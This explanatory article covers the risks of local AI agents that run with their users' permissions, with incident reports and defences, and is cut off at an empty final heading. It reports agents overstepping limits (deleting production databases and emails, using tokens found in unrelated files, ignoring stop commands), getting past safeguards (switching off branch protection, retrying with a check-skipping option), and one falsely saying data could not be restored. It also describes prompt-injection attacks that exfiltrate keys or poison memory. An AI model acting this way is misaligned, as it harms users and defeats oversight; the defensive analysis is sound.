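# Running AI agents with their users' permissions: the risks, the case for allowing it, and the ways to limit the damage

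## What does it mean for an AI agent to run with its user's permissions?

An AI agent is a language model placed in a loop with tools, so that it can run commands, edit files and call online services as well as answer questions. A local agent runs its commands on the user's own computer. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cursor, all built mainly for programmers, can work this way, and unless restricted, their commands can do whatever the user can do. Heaton (2026) explains in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* that the agent gets no account of its own and runs as its user.

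Ordinary programs, such as word processors, also run with the permissions of the person who opens them. An AI agent differs in that it writes its own commands, based partly on text from strangers, whereas a word processor only carries out the actions its menus offer.

### One turn of the agent loop

The model itself never touches the computer. It usually runs in a data centre, takes in text and returns text. In the words of OpenAI, "a model can only propose shell commands", a shell command being a typed instruction to the operating system. Carrying the command out is the job of the harness, an ordinary program on the user's machine. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the steps for Codex, using a request to add a diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces the project:

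1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains descriptions of the available tools, the rules on file and network access, the folder the user is working in, and the request.
2. The model replies with a tool call. In Bolin's example it names the shell tool, the command `cat README.md` (which prints the file) and the folder to run it in.
3. The harness starts that command as a new process, which is the operating system's term for a running program.
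4. The process prints the file. The harness appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model asks for another command or, if it has finished, writes a message to the user, which ends the turn.

The middle steps can repeat hundreds of times in a single turn. *One Prompt, Ten Commands* (Trent, 2026) reports four weeks of data from customers of BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileges. About 132,000 prompts led to some 1.28 million requested shell commands, or nearly ten per prompt. Some of those commands may never have run, but most of what happens on the machine is still several steps removed from anything the user typed.

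Because of step 4, whatever a command prints becomes part of the next prompt, and with a cloud-hosted model that prompt goes to the provider. If the command prints a file of passwords, the passwords leave the machine even without an attacker. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, therefore recommends keeping secrets out of the project folder.

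### Why the agent's actions count as the user's

Permissions come in at step 3, when the harness starts a command and the operating system gives the new process a copy of its parent's identity. On Linux, according to the manual page *credentials(7)*, a child process inherits its parent's user and group IDs, the numbers that stand for an account and the groups it belongs to, and keeps them if it then runs a different program. Windows uses an access token, which Microsoft's *Access tokens* defines as an object holding the identity and privileges of a user account. Every process running on that user's behalf has a copy of the token.

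Each program therefore passes the user's identity to the programs it starts. A developer logs in and opens a terminal, the terminal starts the harness, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts the version-control program git, and git may start another program. All of them carry the developer's identity. When one of these programs tries to open a protected file, Windows checks the program's token, as Microsoft's *What Are Access Tokens?* explains, and Linux checks its IDs. Neither system checks who thought of the command, so `cat README.md` produces the same request and the same result whether the developer typed it or a model proposed it.

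The check looks at what computer scientists call the principal. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) describes this as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so "the unit of accountability". On a laptop the principal is normally the account. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, gives a practical reason for this: a system that keeps a list of permitted users for each file needs a short, stable set of names, and processes come and go too often to serve as names.

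OpenAI's engineers ran into this limit when they tried to cut off network access for Codex's commands on Windows. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that a firewall rule for the user's account would have applied to the real user too, and a rule for Python would have applied to every Python program on the machine. The firewall could single out the agent's commands only when the engineers ran them under separate accounts.

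Security software can recover part of what the permission check ignores by tracing which process started which. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* used such traces to pick out activity that began with an agent, but found that some of this activity looked just like ordinary use or like an intruder's. Even when a trace shows that Claude Code started a command, it can't show that the user wanted it.

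### What a developer's laptop holds

Even if a developer who maintains an online shop has no administrator or other special rights on her laptop, a process that starts under her account can reach roughly the following.

| Within reach | What it is | What it opens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The project folders she works in | The shop itself, if a changed version goes out to customers |
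| SSH keys | Small files that prove her identity to other machines | Company servers, and often the service that hosts the code |
| Cloud tokens | Files that the cloud provider's command-line tool saves after she logs in | Storage, databases and rented machines in the company's account |
| `.env` files | Plain-text settings inside a project, often with passwords | The customer database, the payment service, the email service |
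| Browser sessions | Cookies that keep her logged in to websites | Webmail and administration pages, often with no new password or second factor |

The agent can also reach whatever her laptop can contact over the office network. She has all this access because she needs it herself, and Heaton notes that the keys for putting software into production often sit in the folders the agent is reading.

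The right-hand column matters most. A backup can restore a wiped laptop, but the customer database is on another machine, and nobody can take back a leaked copy of it. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with its access. According to OWASP, a hijacked agent with full developer permissions has a blast radius comparable to that of a hijacked developer workstation.

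Encrypting saved credentials on a laptop doesn't necessarily protect them from an agent that runs as the user. The Windows Data Protection API can encrypt a browser's saved credentials so that only the current user can decrypt them, but Windows treats any process the agent starts as that user. Over seven days in June 2026, attempts to access credentials made up 56.2% of the agent-related activity that Sophos blocked, counted by machine. A rule against decrypting browser credentials in this way accounted for the largest share of those attempts. In the example Sophos examined, Claude Code was using an add-on to automate a browser, and the analysts thought the activity was almost certainly harmless. The percentage covers only what one vendor's product blocked, so it doesn't measure how often agents read credentials, but it does show that they try to in the course of ordinary work.

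### Ambient authority, least privilege and the confused deputy

Miller and colleagues call this kind of access ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens only for people who are allowed through. Unix file permissions work like this. A program asking to open a file presents no credential chosen for the purpose, and the request succeeds or fails. An agent's commands to print the README and to print a private SSH key are therefore the same kind of request, and both succeed.

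The opposing principle is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as every program and every user operating with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its main benefit is limiting the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

A local agent with its user's full permissions violates the principle of least privilege, and carelessness is only part of the reason. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer can work out in advance which permissions a phone app needs because the app has a fixed purpose, which an agent lacks. Their example is a request to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment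 box, and give it access to nothing else in the user's session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request, and it would have to change if the user next asked for a summary of the issue.

An agent with more access than its task requires may use it. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, ran a small test with an agent built on GPT-5.1, now an old model. In four of ten runs, the agent went beyond its task, typically by using the shell where simple file tools would have been enough. In another scenario, secrets were stored in environment variables, settings that a process normally inherits from its parent along with its identity, and the agent accessed them in all ten runs. Ten runs is very few, and Goel studied cloud agents, but inheritance works the same way on a laptop.

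Excess access becomes a more serious problem when someone else can influence how the agent uses it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, was in a directory called SYSX. Staff wanted the compiler to record usage statistics there, so they gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing records.

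The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. The compiler was acting for two parties, with some authority from each, and had no way to specify which authority to use for which file. A program tricked into using its own authority for someone else has been called a confused deputy ever since. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The customer would have had no capability for the billing file, and so could not have passed one to the compiler.

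A local agent resembles the compiler in this story, with one difference. The compiler confused two authorities it held, while the agent may hold only its user's authority but takes in instructions from many places. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in a web page, an email or a bug report. An agent that reads them may follow them as if its user had given them. On permissions alone, this is closer to what Hardy calls the companion problem, the Trojan horse, in which a person runs a program and thereby gives it their authority. Unlike a Trojan horse, which is malicious from the start, an agent can be entirely harmless until it reads the hidden instructions.

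Developers also cannot simply forbid agents to follow instructions they come across, because an agent that ignored all outside text would be of little use. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a tool's documentation, for example, is outside text that is meant to change an agent's behaviour.

### Coding agents, desktop assistants and always-on agents

Local agents differ in how much of this access they use. A coding agent such as Codex normally starts in one project folder, with a task a developer has just given it, and works mainly through the shell. It mostly deals with the source code and the keys stored near it.

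A desktop assistant works on documents, mail and websites, and its user may never have opened a terminal. It may act through connectors, which link it to outside services, or operate the screen with clicks and keystrokes as a person would. When it operates the screen, it has access to more than the user's operating-system account, because the user is already logged in to the website on the screen. Limits are also harder to write for this kind of control, because a rule about clicks can't separate opening a message from deleting it.

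The third kind runs continuously on a machine that its user maintains. The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025. Unlike more established assistants such as Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, it acts without waiting for a prompt (Krebs on Security, 2026). It can manage an inbox and calendar, run programs, browse the web and take part in chats on Signal or WhatsApp, and it is most useful with complete access to its owner's digital life. Its configuration stores the credentials for the services it uses in one place. Often nobody is watching when it acts. A coding agent left to work overnight without supervision has the same problem, so the boundary between the two kinds is not firm.

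### What restriction costs

The two common ways to restrict a local agent are approval prompts and sandboxes. An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse an action before it runs. A sandbox, enforced outside the model, limits the files, networks and processes that the agent's commands can reach. Most coding agents also offer a bypass mode, in which they act without approval prompts, such as Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting.

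For a time, Codex on Windows had approvals but no sandbox, which left users with two options that Wiesen describes as poor. They could approve nearly every command, even those that only read a file, and lose much of the benefit of having an agent. Or they could switch on Full Access mode and give up oversight. A sandbox only partly solves this problem, because if its limits on writing files are too tight, the agent has to keep asking for permission. OpenAI considered using the disposable virtual desktop that comes with some editions of Windows, which Wiesen calls a much stronger box, but rejected it partly because Codex has to work on the user's actual files and tools. OpenAI's default is a compromise that lets Codex read files almost anywhere, write only in the folder it is working in, and use the internet only if the user allows it.

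Restricting programs without breaking legitimate ones was difficult before AI agents existed. Hardy recalls that at Tymshare, every restriction the engineers added to the rules for opening files broke some legitimate program. Goel rates protections for agents on security and autonomy, based on judgement rather than measurement. Human approval and sandboxing both score high on security, but human approval scores low on autonomy and sandboxing scores medium.

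Some experienced people accept this trade-off and grant the access. In *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*, Gold (2026), an engineer with decades of experience in servers and security, describes giving his agents SSH private keys, login tokens and a password for his email. The secrets sit in a vault, and the agents generally use them without seeing their values. Withholding any of them would reduce the harm a mistaken or hijacked agent could do, but it would also reduce the work the agent could do, since an agent that can't log in to a server can't repair it.

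## How do agents cause harm when nobody is attacking them?

An agent with its user's permissions can do damage without an attacker. It only has to make a poor decision that the computer then carries out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

1. Overeager behaviour, or overreach. The agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but does something the user would not have approved, such as using a credential it happened to find.
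2. An honest mistake. The agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
3. Prompt injection. An attacker's hidden instructions redirect the agent.
4. A misaligned model. The agent pursues a goal of its own.

When Anthropic published the list, it did not see misaligned models in practice. It has since described its models' actions in some cybersecurity exercises as misaligned, but considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In some cases the models tried to stop. They also kept to the exercises they had been given, so their behaviour looks much like overreach.

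Overreach is hard to spot because the agent's reasoning looks like sensible problem-solving and contains nothing hostile, even though it goes beyond what the user authorised. Goel calls such agents "benign but fallible" and points out that they can cause harm even when every tool works correctly and the software has no security flaw.

### Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour and has published examples adapted from it. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a project, and developers usually keep some on their own computers and others on a server they share with colleagues. The agent deleted the branches on the server whose names fitted a pattern, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

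Misreading the vague request caused harm only when the server carried out the deletion command. An agent running as its user sends such a command with the user's saved login, so the server will carry it out if the user is allowed to delete branches. If the agent had held a read-only credential, the same misreading would have produced an error message.

An error message doesn't always stop an agent, though. In another case from the log, an agent's login failed partway through a task. A person might have asked for help, but the agent began searching environment variables and configuration files, which it could read because its user could, for other API tokens (credentials that let a program use an online service). Many services accept a token from whoever presents it, so a token issued for one job will also work for another. On a laptop with many saved credentials, a failed login may therefore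 stop an agent only until it finds another credential that works.

The log also records an attempt to run migrations against a production database. A migration changes a database's structure, for instance by adding or removing a column, and production is the live system that customers use. Developers routinely run migrations on test copies. The command is often the same one they would use on production, and a setting that holds the database's address and password determines which database it changes. An agent that has both passwords must choose the right database every time, while one that has only the test password can't make this mistake.

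Other entries follow the same pattern. An agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. Another, told to "cancel my job", tried to delete the job on a cluster with the most similar name. That job could have belonged to someone else. When a safety check stopped a deployment, an agent retried with an option that skips the check.

Anthropic attributes the deleted branches, the uploaded token and the attempted migrations to overeagerness. This is hard to separate from honest mistakes, since an agent that deletes the wrong branches has also misjudged what it was deleting. The company published these examples to introduce a classifier, a second model that blocks such actions, and it chose cases the classifier is meant to catch. The examples show how agents go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

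### What Pluto Security counted

*Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Pluto Security, a company that monitors how organisations use AI, recorded 74,037 findings rated Medium risk or higher in AI conversations from September and October 2026. Tool misuse, Pluto's term for an agent putting data or systems at risk with tools it was legitimately given, made up 55% of them. Prompt injection used to hijack an agent's goal made up less than 1%.

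In one case, recorded in an agent's conversation log, a developer asked a coding agent to merge a change into a project, and the project's branch protection blocked it. Branch protection is a setting that keeps changes out of an important branch until they meet conditions such as a colleague's approval. The agent switched the protection off, merged the change and switched the protection back on. It could do this only because the access it was using included the right to change that setting. Anyone who checked the setting afterwards would have found it on.

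Pluto's percentages come from automated risk ratings, which flag possible trouble rather than confirmed incidents. For example, on 47% of the machines where Pluto raised a Critical alert, an agent had run a recursive delete, which removes a folder and everything in it. Pluto's researchers treat these as pattern matches, not confirmed attacks. Programmers use the same command to clear temporary files, so many of the deletions may have been harmless.

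A count of findings also doesn't measure harm. Wiping a scratch folder and wiping a customer database could each add one to the total. Attacks could do more damage even if they are rarer, because an attacker looks for the most valuable data, while a mistake affects whatever the agent was working on. Pluto's data support only the narrower conclusion that most of the risky behaviour its system detects involves no sign of an attacker.

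Pluto also found that in 94% of organisations with heavy agent use, defined as a thousand or more sessions a month, at least one session had run with approval prompts switched off. With that many sessions, an organisation can easily meet this threshold, and Yotam Perkal, Pluto's director of security research, stresses that the figure is not a share of users.

The type of work seems to matter more than these headline numbers show. In September, Pluto rated 10.2% of the sessions in which an agent wrote code as Medium risk or higher, and 10.6% of the sessions spent building an automation or another agent. The figure was 3.2% for sessions that produced other things, such as documents or messages. In the median organisation Pluto monitors, 55% of the people running coding agents are not developers. Pluto had not broken the findings down by role when Zorz asked, so it is unclear whether inexperience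 explains the higher rates.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, an online programming platform. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's production database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

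Lemkin had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing, and had repeated this eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce it. The SaaStr team also had not realised that the app used a single database for both development and live data. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands, which would have destroyed only test data if the development database had been separate.

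Replit's agent runs on the company's platform rather than on a user's laptop, but it got its access in much the same way. Its permission to erase live records came with the environment it was working in, and nobody had decided that the task required it.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not restore it. This was false, and he recovered the data. He later told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the claim. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and news reports repeated the word. There is little reason to trust that explanation more than the claim about recovery, because a model asked to explain itself generates more text, which may not describe what happened.

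The Stack was sceptical, noting that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, that "production" was an overstatement for a quickly built test project, and that Replit's introductory documentation described how to roll back a database. These are fair reasons to doubt that the incident was a business catastrophe, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

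Replit responded by giving apps separate development and production databases and keeping the agent in the development one by default. It also improved its restore function and announced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change anything. SaaStr judged that separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but that the planning mode would not truly enforce a code freeze.

### The OpenClaw inbox

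An instruction can also fail because the agent no longer has it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails in bulk.

According to Yue, the inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a shorter version. In Yue's case, the shorter version left out the instruction to wait. From then on, the model was working on an email clean-up with no instruction in its prompt to only make suggestions.

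Yue tried to intervene from her phone. A screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it continued to issue commands. One command was labelled a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. She had to run to the computer hosting OpenClaw.

The task she described required only permission to read her mail. OpenClaw also had permission to delete it, and only one sentence in the prompt kept it from doing so. With read-only access, losing that sentence would have caused some failed commands and perhaps a confusing reply.

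Yue had tested the arrangement for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well. In a reply quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said that success had made her overconfident. Her test was reasonable, but weeks on a small inbox could not have revealed a failure that depended on the inbox's size. The newspaper also reports that a software engineer, Chris Boyd, gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account and saw it send more than 500 unsolicited messages.

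### A token in an unrelated file

The agent in Anthropic's log searched for other tokens. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, found another token and used it. Crane, the company's founder, gives his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

Crane was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume and the production database on it in nine seconds.

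The deletion required several kinds of access. The agent could read the unrelated file because it ran with a user's permissions. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Railway's API, which lets programs send it commands, then deleted the volume immediately. Someone deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

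The following morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. When he wrote his account, the newer data still seemed lost. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the database, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

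The two companies disagree about who was at fault. Crane, who had contacted lawyers, wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens were available, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. They agree that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token had far more power than its purpose required, and that Railway's system treated the request like any other from an authenticated program. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

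When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This explanation calls for the same caution as the Replit agent's, but if it is accurate, the agent made an honest mistake about what the credential would let it destroy. It also overreached by using a credential nobody had given it for the task. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to the model, and that the systems receiving its commands must enforce them.

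### A newer model with the same permissions

Models that understand systems better should make fewer honest mistakes, but Anthropic's own assessments give less reason for optimism about overreach. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, had a low overall rate of misaligned behaviour, similar to its predecessor's, but was more prone to "overly agentic behavior" when operating a computer. Another Anthropic report on the model, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, describes "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal trials.

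Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model from June 2026, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and found signs that it was aware of crossing a line during these actions. If that reading is right, explaining the rules more clearly won't be enough to prevent overreach.

More capable models can also find uses for their access that nobody considered. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, describes an example from Anthropic, where he is deputy chief information security officer. His team built an agent to help with problems in the company's live systems. It could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a document about the incident afterwards. It could not edit or delete anything or change permissions. The worst outcome the team could think of was mildly sensitive log entries appearing in an already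 restricted Slack channel.

In November 2025 the team moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent noticed that it had already found the cause of the problem in an error report. The engineer on call had not yet arrived. The agent had no access to the code, but another agent at Anthropic did, and people could reach that agent through Slack. So the first agent messaged it to ask for a fix.

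The second agent wrote the fix, and a human reviewed it before it went into production. Nothing went wrong, and Anthropic has since made this kind of cooperation between agents a regular part of incident response. Clinton sees the episode partly as evidence that the controls worked, because the agents talked in a channel people could see and the code still needed a person's approval.

It also revealed a gap in the original assessment. The team had treated posting in Slack as a way to inform people, but an agent that could work out whom to ask could also use it to get code written. An agent with permission to send messages can in effect use the permissions of whoever acts on them, which now includes other agents. The older model had the same permission but hadn't used it this way, so its record didn't reveal the risk.

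Clinton advises limiting an agent's access and actions without relying on what today's model seems unable to do, and planning for the model that will be available in six months. His incident-response agent had its own account with a short list of permissions, but it still surprised the people who wrote the list. A local agent starts with all of its user's permissions, and a newer model may replace the current one without anyone reconsidering that access. A developer might leave a production password where the agent can access it because the current model has never done so, but the next model might.

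## How do attackers turn an agent's access against its user?

An attacker who can influence an agent doesn't need the user's password, because the agent already runs with the user's permissions. The attacker can try to reach the agent through text it reads, settings files in a project, or a skill, which is an add-on of instructions and code. Malware already on the computer can also use an installed agent. Hostile text does harm only if the model follows its instructions, but a settings file or skill can start a program directly, in which case the model's resistance to manipulation offers no protection.

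### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that these attacks work because models can't reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from. His example is an email that asks someone's AI assistant to forward their password-reset messages to a stranger.

A coding agent reads a lot of text written by strangers. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) list README files, bug reports, code comments, package descriptions and web pages among the places where an attacker can leave instructions for the agent. These are hard to filter out because honest documentation contains instructions too. An attacker can also split a harmful request into innocent-looking fragments across several files, and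 the agent combines the fragments as it works.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, analyses eleven attacks on real products. In one of them, a prompt hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read API keys from a `.env` file and send them to the attacker. Claude Code asked for approval before running many of the commands that could contact unknown addresses, but not before running `ping`, which tests a network connection. The attack sent the keys out through the address lookup that `ping` performs.

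The attack paid off because the agent had inherited the developer's access to both the `.env` file and the network.

Other agents have had the same weakness. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated against Antigravity, Google's programming environment. PromptArmor put instructions in one-pixel type on a web page disguised as an integration guide. The Gemini model followed the instructions, collecting credentials and code from the user's project and sending them out by opening a malicious website.

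An agent that reads hostile text once can also stay compromised afterward. In another of the eleven attacks, a hostile document or website planted instructions in the "Memories" of ChatGPT's Mac app, where the app stores facts about its user. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. Closing the document would not have stopped this, because the instructions were saved in the app.

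### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three abilities that lets an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to send data out.

One tool can supply all three parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service. It could read public bug reports that anyone can write, open the user's private projects, and publish proposed changes containing what it found there. A local agent with its user's full permissions has the trifecta from the start, since the shell alone lets it read the user's files, download a stranger's code, and contact other computers.

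The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary email assistant. If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, the attacker's instructions never reach it. If it works in a test environment without real mail, there is nothing worth stealing. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person has to check each draft, it can't send the stolen mail to the attacker.

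Vendors have mostly worked on closing the routes by which an agent can send data out. According to Willison, this is usually how they fixed the attacks that researchers had reported against their products by mid-2025, almost all of which they fixed promptly. But there are many other routes. For example, an agent can leak data by putting it in the address of an image it loads or a link it offers the user. An egress allowlist, which names the only network destinations the agent's environment may contact, closes many routes at once.

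None of this prevents destruction, because an attacker doesn't need to receive data to delete it. Suppose a developer cuts off her agent's network access and asks it to tidy up a project with a README that contains an attacker's instructions. The agent can't send her source code to anyone, but it can still delete the code. It could also add a security flaw, which she might later publish herself.

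Meta's rule partly covers this. It allows an agent no more than two of three properties in a session unless someone supervises it, and it widens the third property from sending data out to being able to "change state or communicate externally". Deleting a file changes state, so the agent in this example would need supervision. The rule still allows an unsupervised agent to process untrusted content and change things, provided it can't reach private data or sensitive systems.

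Willison, commenting as simonw (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that this pair can also cause harm. How much harm depends on what counts as a sensitive system. If the term covers everything an owner would mind losing, an attacker could destroy little of value, but very few useful agents would qualify.

Both rules also deal only with attackers. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's database without being prompted by hostile text or sending out stolen data. Meta says its rule supplements least privilege and doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges.

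### Project files that act as settings

Developers often open projects written by strangers, and some of the files in these projects configure the developer's tools. Many agents read an instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md`, which Jha and colleagues say guides the whole session. If an attacker controls this file, the harness loads the attacker's text at the start of the session and presents it as the project's rules, so the attack doesn't depend on the agent coming across a particular web page.

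Other settings can start programs. Some editors let a project define a task that runs when a user opens its folder. Some harnesses let a project define commands that run at set points in a session, or connectors that start when the session does. These programs also run as the user, and they can start before the model reads anything. Many tools therefore ask whether the user trusts a folder before applying its settings, but a developer who has just downloaded a project to work on it has an obvious reason to say yes.

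The same problem exists on servers that automatically build and test software. GitInject, a study cited by Jha and colleagues, found that malicious instructions in configuration files could run with the same level of trust as the build system's operator. It reported vulnerabilities in systems that companies were using.

An agent with its user's permissions may also be able to edit the settings that restrict it. If a hijacked agent can rewrite its list of permitted commands, the list offers little protection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the coding agent Amp that let the attacker run arbitrary commands, and classifies it partly as a failure to protect the trusted parts of a system from tampering.

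### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A skill for OpenClaw, the always-on agent, is a package built around a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts. Most users find skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, according to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026). Installing a skill can add both code that runs with the user's permissions and text that the model follows. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through the accounts the agent is logged in to.

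In early 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the ClawHub marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which appeared to belong to a single campaign that it named ClawHavoc (Koi, 2026). By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824, so their share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. Bitdefender, another security company, had reported that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious.

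These figures count listings, and many of the listings were near-copies under slightly different names. They don't show how many people installed one.

Most of the ClawHavoc skills were designed to trick users into installing malware, which their professional-looking documentation listed as a "prerequisite". On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions and SSH keys. Once installed, it ran with the user's permissions and no longer depended on the agent.

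A few skills made more direct use of OpenClaw. One posed as a weather tool, read the file where OpenClaw keeps its credentials and sent the contents to an outside server. Two others offered working searches of a betting market, but a line hidden in their code gave the attacker remote control of the computer when someone ran a search. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed that line.

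OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill on ClawHub. In its announcement, OpenClaw says it blocks skills the scan rates malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and rescans every skill daily. It also calls scanning "not a silver bullet", because a skill can do harm through plain-language instructions that match no known virus. As part of the scan, a language model looks for such instructions, but a carefully worded skill may get past it too.

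### Microsoft's five steps

A malicious skill can do damage long after its installation. Microsoft sets out how in a scenario for OpenClaw, which it presents as a plausible attack and not as a report of a particular incident:

1. **Distribution.** The attacker publishes a skill on ClawHub, perhaps disguised as a useful tool, and promotes it in the places where users exchange tips.
2. **Installation.** A developer installs it because it seems to suit a task. The agent may also install it on its own, and in a permissive setup nobody has to approve this.
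3. **Access to the agent's state.** The attacker goes after the agent's saved tokens, settings and transcripts, along with the task files and schedules that determine what it does in future.
4. **Reuse of privileges.** With valid tokens, the attacker sends ordinary requests to the user's online services.
5. **Persistence.** The attacker leaves lasting changes, such as a new scheduled task, a tool that stays approved, or permission for another app to use the account.

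Because of the inherited access, the attacker doesn't have to break into the company's mail or cloud services at step 4. Those services receive a valid token and respond as they would to the user. Microsoft notes that this activity often looks like legitimate automation. Deleting the skill may not be enough because of step 5. The stolen tokens still work until someone revokes them, and a changed schedule can bring the attacker's instructions back the next day.

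Microsoft also describes a variant that doesn't use a skill. Some users set their agents to regularly check Moltbook, a site where agents post and read messages. One hostile post there can reach many agents, but it can do serious damage only through those with extensive access and weak controls. Microsoft sells tools for detecting such attacks, but its first recommendation is to keep OpenClaw off ordinary work computers, which doesn't require buying them.

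### One visit to a web page

OpenClaw also had a serious flaw in its own code. On 1 February 2026 the security company depthfirst described an attack that let an attacker take over the agent and the computer it ran on after one visit to a malicious web page. According to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), more than 100,000 developers were already using OpenClaw.

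The user controls OpenClaw through a browser page that connects to the gateway, a program on the computer. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), which reproduces the security advisory, explains that the page accepted a gateway address from a link without checking it, then immediately connected to that address and sent the user's saved token. An attacker who received the token could use it to control the real gateway.

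Many users had set OpenClaw to accept connections only from their own computer, but this didn't protect them, because the attacker's web page could connect through the victim's browser, which was on that computer.

OpenClaw's other protections failed because the attacker could turn them off without finding a flaw in them. OpenClaw could ask the user before running a dangerous command, and it could confine commands to a container, a kind of sandbox. The stolen token included permission to change both settings.

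The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. It affected every version before 2026.1.29. OpenClaw's developers fixed it in that version by making the control page ask before connecting to a new gateway. The attack depthfirst published was a demonstration and did not target real users. It did not involve deceiving a model, so an agent whose model was immune to prompt injection would have been just as exposed. Security engineers know this kind of flaw from other web software. It was so dangerous here because the program behind it could run commands as the user and held the keys to the user's accounts.

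### The Nx compromise

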